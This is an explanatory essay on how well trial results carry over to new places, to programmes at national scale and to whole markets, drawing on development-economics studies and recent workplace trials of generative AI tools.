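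Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, measured how well results in development economics generalize, using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme. In the median case, a reader who knew only the results of similar programmes elsewhere would be right 67% of the time about whether a new one helped or harmed, compared with 50% by chance. The typical error was about twice the size of the average effect. According to Collins's *Generalisability*, a guide for people who run trials, the version published in 2020 gave worse figures. Predictions of whether a programme helped or harmed were right 61% of the time, and the typical error was 249% of the average effect.

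Programmes differ widely around this median. Readers could predict the sign of the effect at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria, conditional cash transfers on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial training, they would do only slightly better than chance. This is partly because, when a programme's average effect is close to zero, small differences between sites can change the sign, and even small errors are large as a percentage of the effect. Forecasters should therefore look at the size of the errors in real units before deciding that a type of programme is unpredictable. Vivalt estimated that chance error explained only about 9% of the variation between results, so larger samples would not have helped much.

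Better predictions are possible with enough data. The economists Rajeev Dehejia, Cristian Pop-Eleches and Cyrus Samii used a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a researcher assigns the treatment. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are somewhat more likely to have a third. According to an article from the IGC, a research centre that works on economic growth, the test used 160 combinations of country and year, from more than 60 countries over some 50 years. The effect on the probability of a third child ranged from slightly below zero to 15 percentage points.

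The three economists then predicted the effect in each new place from the places already studied. As data accumulated, the average error came close to zero when they used the most similar earlier case, judged by traits such as education and income per head, but not when they used all the earlier cases. A difference in education of one standard deviation between the two places produced an error of about 5 percentage points, roughly as large as the effect itself. Physical distance mattered much less. A neighbouring country in the same year was a better guide than the same country at an earlier date.

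These results are encouraging, but an average error near zero can include large errors in opposite directions that cancel out. Few technologies will ever have 160 comparable experiments. If the finding about dates also applies to technology, an old trial at the forecaster's own firm may predict the technology's effects there less accurately than a recent trial at a similar firm nearby.

### Bounds

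Forecasters who doubt these assumptions can calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the earlier example, accounting for experience cut the predicted gain from 17.5% to 7%, a fall of 10.5 points. Unmeasured differences between the trial and the target population would have to remove another 7 points to eliminate the gain, which is two-thirds of the effect of experience. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Emily Oster have developed a simple approximation based on this kind of comparison.

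Whether two-thirds is a lot depends on what the researchers recorded. If they recorded experience, type of task and quality of past work, the differences they didn't record probably matter less than those they did. If they recorded only age and sex, two-thirds would be easy to reach.

This reasoning failed in the Opower trials. The measured differences suggested that later sites would save more than early ones, but the later sites saved less. The unmeasured differences must therefore have worked in the opposite direction and been more than twice as strong. Allcott concluded that nobody could have inferred their size or direction from the measured ones.

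A forecaster can also bound the average effect without comparisons to measured traits, by assuming a worst and best case for the people a trial left out. Suppose a trial left out occupations that employ 30% of the workforce, reweighting gives a 7% gain for the other 70%, and nobody believes the effect in the missing occupations could be below −10% or above 35%. The national average must then lie between 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 10, which is about 2%, and 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 35, which is about 15%. The range is wide, but it requires few assumptions about the missing occupations. Because its width comes from those occupations, a small trial there would be more useful than another one among office workers.

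Peters, Langbein and Roberts (2017), in *Generalization in the Tropics*, describe a third approach, by the economist Michael Gechter. A forecaster usually knows the outcomes of people in the new place without the treatment. Gechter assumes that, among people who would have the same outcome without the treatment, the spread of outcomes with it is the same in the trial and in the new place. This gives a range for the effect rather than a single number, because researchers never observe the same person both with and without the treatment.

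### A weak study from the right place or a strong one from the wrong place

Suppose a ministry has no trial from its own country. It could use a good trial from abroad or a weaker local study that compares users with non-users. Many guides to evidence rank the trial first, but Pritchett and Sandefur argue that this is often a mistake. They compare the expected errors of the two:

> (error of a local study)² = (sampling error)² + (selection bias)²
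>
> (error of an imported trial)² = (sampling error)² + variance of the true effect between places

A non-randomised local study predicts local effects better than an experiment done elsewhere if its selection bias is smaller than the difference in effects between the two places. Pritchett and Sandefur apply this to class sizes. In an Indian experiment, ten more pupils in a class raised test scores by 0.064 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. A simple comparison of large and small classes in the same data gave 0.027. In a randomised trial in Tennessee, ten more pupils lowered scores by 0.27. If the Indian experiment is right, the simple comparison had a squared error of 0.0014, and applying the Tennessee result to India would have given 0.112, about 80 times as large.

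They did the same for four other sets of studies, including private schooling and the effect of education on wages, and the local study was better each time. They describe the exercise as illustrative because it rests on very few comparisons. The exercise also puts imported evidence at some disadvantage, since a ministry could average several foreign trials instead of relying on one. Averaging can't remove the differences between places, though.

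Observational studies of class size give widely different results in different countries. If the result of one trial held everywhere, those differences would have to come entirely from bias and chance, with selection varying greatly between countries while the true effect didn't vary at all. Pritchett and Sandefur also see no reason to believe this. They want more trials, run by the organisations that will use the results in the places where they will use them.

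Allcott found the opposite for Opower, where trials from other sites predicted a site's effect better than a non-experimental study of the site itself. This difference is consistent with the two formulas. The letters changed electricity use by only 1% or 2%, so even a modest bias in a before-and-after comparison, from a mild winter, for example, could be larger than the effect. The true effects varied between sites by less than half a percentage point, while class-size effects varied much more between countries.

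The effects of AI coding tools, like those of class sizes, seem to vary widely between settings. Earlier trials found large speed-ups, while METR's first trial found a slowdown. The tools and tasks differed, and chance explains some of the gap, but results that vary by tens of percentage points between settings are a poor basis for predicting the effect in a new one. A firm's own before-and-after study of how long tasks take could be off by 10 or 20 points and still do better than a trial from elsewhere. The firm would have to time the tasks rather than rely on programmers' estimates, because METR's programmers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

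### Knowing why a treatment works

Deaton and Cartwright think that comparing traits and averaging results can't solve the problem on their own. A randomised trial has the great advantage of requiring almost no prior knowledge, so it can persuade people who distrust experts. Deaton and Cartwright argue that this becomes a disadvantage when someone wants to use the result elsewhere, because the trial gives an average effect without explaining what produced it. A treatment may work only when some other cause is present, and a forecaster who doesn't know about that cause can't check whether the new place has it. They want researchers to find out "why things work" as well as what works.

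Suppose an AI assistant helps new customer-service agents because it suggests answers that experienced colleagues gave to similar questions. A forecaster who knows this would expect little from the assistant at a new firm with no records of past answers, even if its staff matched those in the trial on age, experience and education. Reweighting the trial results by those traits would not correct for the missing records.

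Ganong and colleagues give the example of an analyst who wants to predict the long-term effect of training on people who have been unemployed for a long time. No study in their data covers exactly that case, but some cover the short-term effect on the same people, and others cover the long-term effect on people receiving unemployment benefits. Borrowing freely from these studies gives a forecast gain of about 10 percentage points in employment, with a standard deviation of 1 point or less. The standard deviation is 7 points if the analyst borrows only from close matches. The choice depends on whether the analyst thinks training works the same way for both groups, which is a question for economic theory.

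Theories can also be wrong. Most of the experts who forecast METR's first trial presumably had sensible reasons for expecting AI to save time. A theory deserves more trust if someone has used it to correctly predict the result of a new trial.

Researchers who run trials have replied to these criticisms. Peters and colleagues summarise a proposal by Abhijit Banerjee and co-authors to start with a trial under ideal conditions, then run further trials to refine the programme until it works under ordinary ones. Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster argue that forecasters should apply a trial's findings about human behaviour elsewhere, but judge separately whether the programme suits local conditions. A forum post, *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, reports that Glennerster thinks generalising is much less of a problem than Vivalt does,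 and isn't convinced by how Vivalt measured it.

Glennerster's position may be compatible with Vivalt's results. Vivalt measured how well a reader could predict a result from similar programmes alone. Bates and Glennerster would expect a reader to do better by also considering how people behave and what local conditions are like. Their advice is close to Deaton and Cartwright's, since both require the forecaster to understand why a treatment worked. The two pairs disagree mostly about how often researchers understand this well enough to forecast.

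Papers often leave out the information readers need to judge whether a result applies elsewhere. Peters and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of policies in developing countries, published in eight leading economics journals between 2009 and 2014. Of these papers, 96% drew conclusions beyond the people studied. But 44% discussed what would happen if the programme expanded, 46% discussed whether its effect would change in the long run, and only 20% discussed how the treatment in the trial differed from what people would get in ordinary use.

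More of the papers, 77%, discussed who the results apply to, but Peters and colleagues counted any mention of the target population, even one they found implausible. They propose that journals require a checklist, as medical journals do, on which authors must state how their participants and treatment compare with those a policymaker would have.

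## Moving from a closely run trial to ordinary use

A forecaster can pick a sound trial, adjust its result for the people and places the forecast covers, and still overestimate the effect, because researchers usually run a treatment more carefully than anyone will afterwards. They choose and train the staff, and check that participants do what they agreed to. When the trial ends, a ministry or an IT department takes over, and its staff have other work.

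Health researchers call the resulting loss a "voltage drop". Chambers, Glasgow and Stange (2013) already treated the idea as familiar in *The dynamic sustainability framework*, and the economist John List later made the term widely known with his book *The Voltage Effect*. He told UChicago News that a result can look large in the first study and become small when the programme grows. *The effect of adapting Hospital at Home to facilitate implementation and sustainment*, a study of hospital care in patients' own homes, distinguishes voltage drop, the benefit lost when patients and settings become more varied, from "program drift", the benefit lost when staff depart from the original protocol. List uses "voltage drop" for both.

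### Four sources of loss

Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, in *What Can We Learn From Experiments*, set out to explain why effects shrink at scale. The TMW Center's *An Economic Framework of Scaling*, a summary from the University of Chicago centre behind the model, lists four sources of loss:

- errors in statistical inference, when the pilot's result was partly luck
- properties of the population, when the pilot's participants gain more than other people would
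- properties of the situation, when the pilot's staff or working conditions are unusually good
- spillovers and general-equilibrium effects, which a small pilot is too small to cause

Moving from a trial to ordinary use mostly changes the conditions, though it also changes who takes part. This differs from the winner's curse, which is an error of inference, and from the problem at Opower's early sites, which was largely their population. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019) point out in *The Science of Using Science* that researchers can unintentionally recruit unusually responsive people. People who expect to gain most will join a study for less money, so a researcher on a fixed budget tends to recruit them.

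Participants in a trial also follow instructions better. Doctors supervise patients more closely during a drug trial than after it, and hospital staff wash their hands less reliably in ordinary work than in studies of handwashing. The effect on take-up is simple arithmetic, if people who don't use a treatment get nothing from it:

> average effect on everyone offered the treatment = share who use it × average effect on those who use it

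Suppose 90% of a trial's participants use a tool and gain 20% from it, so the average gain is 18%. In ordinary use, 45% of people use it and, with less training, they gain 12%. The average gain is then 5.4%, less than a third of what the trial predicted.

Skilled staff also get scarcer as a programme grows. A research team needs only a handful of good people and can often find them cheaply, such as graduate students who will work for a good reference. A national programme needs thousands, and must either pay more or accept weaker ones. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues give class sizes as an example. After the Tennessee trial, the state gave its poorest districts money to shrink their classes, but the average class size there fell only from 26 pupils to 25. California did cut class sizes across the state, but its schools hired many teachers with neither experience nor full certification to do so,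 which reduced the benefit, especially in schools with many poor pupils.

Scaling up a programme can make it cheaper or easier to deliver. The cost per school of one American programme for improving pupils' behaviour fell as states built up their own trainers. In Indonesia, only 30% of targeted households received an information card about a rice subsidy during a pilot, but almost all got one once the scheme went national, apparently because the government could then use its regular delivery system.

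### Kenya's contract teachers

Most comparisons between a pilot and its expansion mix several changes, because the place, year and people differ. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by randomising who ran the programme. Earlier trials had found that pupils learned more when a charity paid for an extra teacher on a short contract, which the school could renew if the teacher did well. In 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would pay for such teachers too.

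Bold and colleagues studied 192 state primary schools with large classes, spread over all eight provinces. World Vision, an international charity, managed one extra contract teacher in each of 64 schools. The Ministry of Education did the same in another 64, with identical contracts and dates, and the remaining 64 got no extra teacher. After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher than the control group. The effect in the ministry's schools was indistinguishable from zero.

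Differences between the teachers explained little of this. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary from a network that promotes randomised trials, gives figures on how the two organisations ran the programme:

| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher attendance | 72.7% | 62.8% |
| Salary delay | 2 months | 3 months |
| Schools that had a monitoring visit | 96.1% | 85% |

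Of the last two, only the salary delays were associated with significantly smaller gains in test scores. These gaps also seem too small to eliminate the whole effect, so motivation probably mattered too. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and in September 2011 the government made them permanent. The teachers in the trial were not part of that deal, but a short contract does little to motivate teachers who expect it to become permanent, and those working for the ministry were less likely than the charity's teachers to believe that their contracts depended on performance.

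The ministry's schools did worse partly because the ministry was a weaker manager and partly because it was hiring thousands of other teachers at the same time, and the trial can't fully separate the two causes. The estimated size of the government effect also depends on adjusting for pupils' starting scores, which were higher in the ministry's schools by an amount that chance could explain.

Some versions of the programme did work under the ministry. J-PAL reports a gain of 0.53 standard deviations in government schools that combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teachers. Only four schools had that combination, so the estimate is very uncertain. But the national programme used two-year contracts that schools could not renew, which removed the reward for good work.

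### Farmer field schools

In a farmer field school, a group of farmers meets every week in a nearby field, usually to learn how to control pests with less pesticide. A facilitator helps them run comparisons and draw their own conclusions. About 12 million farmers in more than 90 countries have attended one. Waddington and White (2014), in *Farmer field schools*, reviewed over 500 documents on these programmes for 3ie. In pilots, farmers learned more, changed their practices and earned more, with yields about 13% higher on average. They found no evidence of positive effects for national programmes that ran for longer.

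3ie explains that it is hard to find facilitators who can help people learn instead of lecturing them, and many large programmes went back to lectures. Local staff often got too little training and treated the schools as one more duty. Planners had also hoped that trained farmers would teach their neighbours, which would have made the programme much cheaper per person, but the neighbours didn't pick up the methods. Farmers seem to need to try the methods and see the results for themselves.

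Differences in study quality may explain some of the contrast between pilots and national programmes. Waddington and White found bigger effects in studies with a high risk of bias than in those with a medium risk. None of the studies had a low risk, and very few covered programmes at scale. The evidence that effects shrink at scale is therefore weaker here than in Kenya, where one team measured both versions in the same way.

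### How Pratham got its method into government schools

Pratham, an Indian education charity, groups children for part of the day by what they already know instead of by age, an approach called "teaching at the right level". Mapping Ignorance's *How to scale up a pilot program* summarises research on the approach by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and his co-authors. In the first trial, in two cities between 2001 and 2004, Pratham hired and trained tutors to take pupils who had fallen behind out of class for two hours a day. Test scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations.

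Pratham couldn't afford to pay tutors in every village, so it switched to volunteers. The children who came still learned much more, but many volunteers gave up and fewer than one in five eligible children took part. When Pratham expanded the volunteer classes to 33 million children, its national survey of learning showed no improvement.

From 2008, Pratham worked with government schools in Bihar and Uttarakhand. Giving teachers Pratham's materials had no measurable effect, with or without training. But government teachers in Bihar could clearly use Pratham's method, because they produced large gains with it in a one-month summer camp. They mostly didn't use it during the school year because they thought their job was to finish the syllabus. Observers in Bihar saw at most one class in ten grouped by level.

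In the next state, Haryana, the designers kept the teaching method and changed the organisation around it. Every school added an hour to its day, and programme schools reserved it for Pratham's classes. Children changed rooms according to their test results, so teachers did not have to decide whether to regroup them. The government's own school supervisors spent 15 to 20 days teaching with the method, then trained the teachers and kept visiting them. In a trial of 400 schools, half ran the programme. More than 90% of those schools grouped their pupils, and Hindi scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

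Where ordinary teaching was very weak, Pratham sent its own staff and volunteers into schools for 10 or 20 days at a time. In Uttar Pradesh this raised scores by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, more than twice the gain in the first trial. Pupils in the control schools there were learning very little, which left more room for improvement.

It took five randomised trials and several years to get this far. The trials of government delivery covered a few hundred schools each, because a trial only has to be large enough to measure the effect. Their value came from having ordinary officials and teachers run the treatment. A firm that wants to know what an AI tool will do for 10,000 employees can likewise learn something from a trial with 200 of them, provided its usual managers and IT staff do the training without the vendor present.

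### Trials of generative AI at work

Four studies did much to set expectations for generative AI in the workplace. All began before 2025 and used models that are now several generations old, so their results are more useful as a historical record than as a guide to current tools.

In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and brief reports. Those who could use ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and evaluators scored their work 18% higher.

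In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua and co-authors tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with access to it completed about 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. On a business problem chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely than the control group to get the right answer.

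Two other papers studied people doing their own jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents while their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The company introduced it in stages, without randomising. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour, with gains of roughly 30% for the least experienced and almost none for the best. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and co-authors, 2026) combined three randomised trials of an AI coding assistant, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used it completed about 26% more tasks, but with a standard error of 10 percentage points, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

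The time savings in writing were larger than the output gains among support agents and developers doing their normal work, as the voltage drop would lead us to expect. This is weak evidence, though, because the tasks, tools and measures all differ.

### The same kind of tools in ordinary offices

Results from everyday deployment have been more modest. The Copilot trial by Dillon and co-authors found a small time saving on email and none in meetings. In late 2024 the UK government gave the same product to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure relies on their own estimates, which METR's developer trials showed can be badly wrong. The UK's Department for Business and Trade separately evaluated its 1,000 licences and found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

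*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but more than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Workers in the US, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

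These answers are more consistent with the trials than they seem. Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on suitable writing tasks, those tasks take up 10% of paid hours, and half the staff use the tool. The firm saves 2% of its hours. If employees turn half of that time into extra output, output rises by about 1%. An executive could easily miss a change that small in sales per employee, which varies for many other reasons, so "no effect" in such a survey probably means no effect big enough to notice.

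### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a much more determined attempt to raise productivity with AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it into the product. The company paid for AI tools with no usage limits.

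He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Little changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further with heavier use.

The company didn't randomise who used AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46x at April 2026 levels of use. Their other methods also showed gains, but of quite different sizes. They checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to hit the target, and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 to 61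 lines. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

A small pilot would probably miss the strain that a new tool puts on the next step of the work. Suppose 100 programmers each propose two changes a week and their reviewers can check 240. If a pilot gives ten of the programmers a tool that doubles their output, the total rises from 200 to 220, which the reviewers can handle. If all 100 get the tool, they propose 400 changes, but the reviewers can still check only 240, so output rises by 20% instead of 100%.

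At the company, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than similar changes by the same author. Human review slowed the work, but the company still hit its target because it automated more of the checking. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before.

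The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure misses slow damage such as code nobody understands. A hospital or bank that must have a person check every document could not avoid the bottleneck in the same way.

### Explaining the smaller gains

Low use explains much of the difference between trials and ordinary use. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among the developers whom He and colleagues studied, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. This comparison overstates the benefit of heavy use, because productive people have more uses for the tool. The randomised Copilot trial avoids that problem. It found that becoming a regular user saved nearly three times as much email time as receiving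 a licence, which implies that the licence turned only about a third of workers into regular users.

Pushing everyone to use the tool may not give everyone the regular users' gains, because some people may use it rarely for the simple reason that it suits little of their work. Dell'Acqua and co-authors found that consultants did worse when they used AI on a task it was poorly suited to. A study by He and colleagues found a gain of 44% in newer code but a statistically insignificant 12% in code from before 2022, which fits the slowdown in METR's early-2025 study of programmers working on large, mature projects.

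An office worker who finishes her email early may also use the saved time to answer messages faster, do a task more carefully or go home on time, and none of these shows up in sales per employee. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that Danish workers who used chatbots saved some time while their pay and hours hardly changed. The developers with a doubling target, by contrast, were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Their public target probably gave them a reason to turn spare time into output, which most of the office workers in the Copilot trials did not have.

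Older models can't be the reason ordinary use looked worse than the early trials. Noy and Zhang tested a 2022 chatbot, while the executives answered the survey three years later, when their staff had far better tools. Both the trials and the survey probably understate what current tools can do, since the trials used older models and the executives were describing three years in which AI was mostly weaker than it is now.

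He and colleagues tested whether AI users' lead in output over non-users grew after each of three Claude releases between September 2025 and February 2026. They found no significant extra gain, but the estimates are imprecise because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. The test also assumes that the new models didn't affect non-users' output, but the company's automated reviewers served everyone. Output across the whole company rose steeply in early 2026. AI's effect on throughput was about 1.5x if none of that shared rise came from AI, and 2.09x if all of it did. He and colleagues can't narrow this range because their method doesn't measure effects of AI that reached every developer in the same month.

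## Accounting for effects that appear only when many people are treated

Suppose 100 job seekers in a town compete for 40 jobs, and coaching makes a seeker 1.5 times as likely to get a job as an uncoached one. If a charity coaches ten of them, 57% of the coached seekers find work, against 38% of the rest, so a trial would measure an effect of 19 percentage points. If the charity then coaches all 100, nobody has an advantage, and there are still only 40 jobs, so 40% of seekers find work, as they did before any coaching.

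The 19 points slightly overstate the gain even for the ten people in the trial. If nobody had been coached, 40% of them would have found work, so they gained 17 points. The other two points arise because coached seekers took some of the control group's jobs, which lowered that group's chances from 40% to 38%. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, an economics paper on trials in markets, makes the general point that a treatment affects the control group through the market.

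### How markets respond

Displacement, as in the coaching example, also happens between firms. If one café in a town uses a new tool to cut its prices by 10%, it might attract 30% more customers, mostly from other cafés. If every café does the same, none can draw customers from the others by being cheaper, and sales might rise by only 5%, as people visit cafés more often. Economists call the switching between sellers a substitution effect and the growth of the whole market a scale effect. A small trial measures mainly the substitution effect, which disappears when every firm adopts the tool.

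Extra supply can lower prices or wages, sometimes by enough to reverse a trial's result. Suppose a new seed raises a farmer's potato harvest by 20%. A farmer in a small trial sells the extra potatoes at the old price and earns 20% more. If every farmer plants the seed, the price must fall sharply, say by 30%, before shoppers will buy all the extra potatoes. Each farmer then earns 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times as much as before, a loss of 16%. Shoppers gain from cheaper potatoes, so the forecast depends on whose gains and losses the forecaster counts.

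Low prices then drive some farmers out of business, and the price recovers part of the way. High profits have the opposite effect because they attract new firms. Both take years, so a one-season pilot will end before they happen.

Treatments that raise people's incomes also raise demand, which can push up prices if sellers can't easily supply more. Filmer and co-authors studied a programme in the Philippines that paid poor families a monthly sum in randomly chosen villages. As Munro and colleagues recount, children in the paid families became healthier, but other children in the same villages became less healthy than similar children elsewhere. The paid families bought more eggs, and the price rose because remote villages couldn't easily get more. Unpaid families then bought less protein. Comparing paid and unpaid families within a village would have made the harm to the unpaid children look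 like part of the programme's benefit.

### Randomising how many people get the treatment

Researchers can measure these responses by varying the saturation from one area to another. A randomised saturation design has four steps:

1. Divide the country into areas, each containing most of the market that the treatment might affect.
2. Choose at random what share of people to treat in each area, such as none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all.
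3. Within each area, choose that share of people at random.
4. Measure outcomes for everyone, including people in the areas with no treatment.

The coaching example would give these results if the researchers ran it in many towns with 100 seekers and 40 jobs each:

| Share coached | Coached seekers who find work | Other seekers who find work | Gap within the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none coached | 40% | none |
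| 10% | 57% | 38% | 19 points |
| 25% | 53% | 36% | 18 points |
| 50% | 48% | 32% | 16 points |
| 75% | 44% | 29% | 15 points |
| 100% | 40% | all coached | none |

An ordinary trial in any one of the partly coached towns would find a gap of 15 to 19 points, although the coaching created no jobs anywhere. Researchers can detect the displacement by comparing uncoached seekers across towns, which differ, apart from chance, only in the share of other people coached. As that share rises, uncoached seekers' chances of finding a job fall from 40% to 29%. In the notation used earlier, this comparison estimates the average of Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0), the spillover. Comparing fully coached towns with uncoached ones estimates the full-rollout effect, which here is zero.

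*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) used this design to study job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in France. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets, such as cities, a share of job seekers to help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose whom to help within each market.

Eight months later, the programme had significantly raised the chance that a job seeker assigned to it was in stable work, compared with job seekers who got no help. Researchers running an ordinary trial would probably have stopped there and recommended the programme. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains didn't last and seemed to have come partly at the expense of eligible seekers who got no help. This displacement occurred mostly in weak labour markets and in places where the seekers competed mainly with other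 educated workers. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

When jobs are scarce, a jobseeker who finds one through placement help has usually taken a job that someone else would have got. When employers have vacancies they can't fill, placement help can fill some of them sooner and raise total employment. Retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation could therefore look useful in a pilot run during a boom, but achieve little in a recession when a government needs it.

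### How large the areas must be

The design works only if most of the effects stay inside each area. Suppose coaching helps residents of one town get ten jobs, five of which would otherwise have gone to other people in the town and five to people in the next town. The total number of jobs is unchanged. But researchers will measure a gain of five jobs if they compare the coached town with a distant one, and a gain of ten if they compare it with the next town, which has lost five.

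Larger areas contain more of the effects, but a country has fewer large areas, and precision depends mostly on the number of areas. The French study had 235 areas and five treatment shares, or 47 areas per share on average. Suppose the proportion of job seekers who find work varies between areas with a standard deviation of 5 points. Researchers comparing two shares would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points. If they instead divided the country into ten large regions and treated everyone in five of them, the difference would have to be about 9 points for the same chance of detection, however many people lived in each region.

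The right size for the study areas depends on how far the market extends. A remote Philippine village is close to a complete market for eggs, and a city is a reasonable approximation for many jobs, but translators compete with translators everywhere. If researchers gave an AI translation tool to every translator in some cities and none in others, the price of translation would hardly change in any city. The measured effect would be much the same whatever share of a city's translators got the tool, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that a national rollout wouldn't affect prices either.

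Some effects reach every area at once, whatever its size, such as the taxes that pay for a programme and changes in interest rates or in the price of goods sold nationwide. Because these effects touch treated and untreated areas alike, a comparison between areas cancels them out. Economists call the omitted part the missing intercept.

### Tuition subsidies and graduate wages

Researchers usually have to calculate a national market's response with an economic model, because they have no second country to use as a control. Heckman, Lochner and Taber did this for American college fees in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998). Researchers had usually predicted the effect of a national subsidy from how many more people enrolled in places with lower fees. But a national subsidy would produce more graduates everywhere, which would lower graduates' wages and make college less worthwhile.

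Heckman and colleagues modeled an economy in which people differ in learning ability, save money and decide whether to attend college, and employers use graduates, non-graduates and capital to produce goods. They matched the model to the United States of the mid-1980s, then added a $500 subsidy paid for by a proportional tax. With wages held fixed, college attendance rose by 5.3%. When wages could adjust, it rose by 0.46%, less than a tenth as much.

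A simple feedback formula makes it easier to judge whether such a large reduction is believable:

> final change = direct change ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the number of people who decide against college, because of lower graduate wages and higher taxes, for each student in the net increase in enrollment. If k is 1, the market response halves the direct effect. The two results imply a k of about 10.5, which means would-be students respond very strongly to small changes in what a degree will earn them.

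That requires people to foresee the wage changes. When Heckman and colleagues assumed instead that people ignore them, the short-run rise in attendance was much closer to the 5.3%. The gap was also large when they varied the tax schedule and let tuition costs rise with enrolment, but all of these checks used the same basic model. The result is good evidence that wage adjustment can remove most of the effect measured in a trial. The size of the reduction is much less certain, and a forecast for the first few years should probably assume a smaller one.

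Heckman and colleagues also simulated a $5,000 subsidy to see who gains and loses. With fixed wages, about 24% of people would switch to attending college. With adjusting wages, only 2.5% did, and 0.3% who would have gone to college no longer went. Most of the changes in earnings happened to people whose choice never changed, as these lifetime figures in 1995 dollars show:

| | Would skip college either way | Would attend college either way |
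|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 53% | 44% |
| Change in earnings before the new tax | +$9,500 | −$7,700 |
| After the new tax | −$24 | −$18,200 |
| After the new tax and the subsidy | −$24 | +$420 |

The subsidy raised the earnings of people who skipped college by making workers without degrees scarcer, and it lowered graduates' earnings by making graduates more common. A researcher who used either group as a control would mistake changes caused by the subsidy for a trend that would have happened anyway. Researchers could make the same mistake if they use workers without an AI tool to represent the world before AI, when the tool has already changed what employers will pay those workers.

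### India's rural employment scheme

A market response can also be much larger than the direct effect. India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme gives rural households paid work on public projects. In *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) studied a reform that improved the scheme. The reform reached sub-districts in random order, so the researchers could compare whole local economies instead of individual households.

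The reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%. Only about 2 points of the 14% rise in earnings came from the scheme itself. The other 12 came mostly from private employers, who paid higher wages and hired more people. A pilot with a few households per village would probably have measured a rise of close to 2%, because a landowner has little reason to raise wages when hardly any of his workers have a better alternative.

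Employers hired more people even though wages rose. Muralidharan and colleagues think the main reason is that a few landowners had the power to hold wages down. Suppose a landowner employs ten workers at 100 rupees a day, and an eleventh would come for 110. The eleventh worker's labour is worth 150 rupees, but the landowner would have to pay everyone 110. Hiring the eleventh would therefore cost him 110 plus ten raises of 10, or 210, so he doesn't hire. If a public scheme then offers everyone in the village 110, he has to pay his ten workers that much anyway. The eleventh now costs only 110, so he hires.

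Several findings fit this explanation better than a general rise in productivity. The lowest wage workers would accept rose. The returns to owning land fell, as they would if landowners had been keeping money that now went to workers. Employment also grew more in villages where fewer people owned the land. The number of businesses outside farming grew, and they hired more staff despite the higher wages, probably because local people had more to spend.

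This evidence does not justify adding large market gains to the forecast for every employment programme. In Addis Ababa, a public works programme raised private wages but reduced private employment. The Indian estimate comes from improving an existing scheme, and because it compares sub-districts, it leaves out any effect that was the same across the whole country. The Indian study does show that a small pilot's result is not necessarily the most a programme could achieve.

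### Estimating the response from a single market

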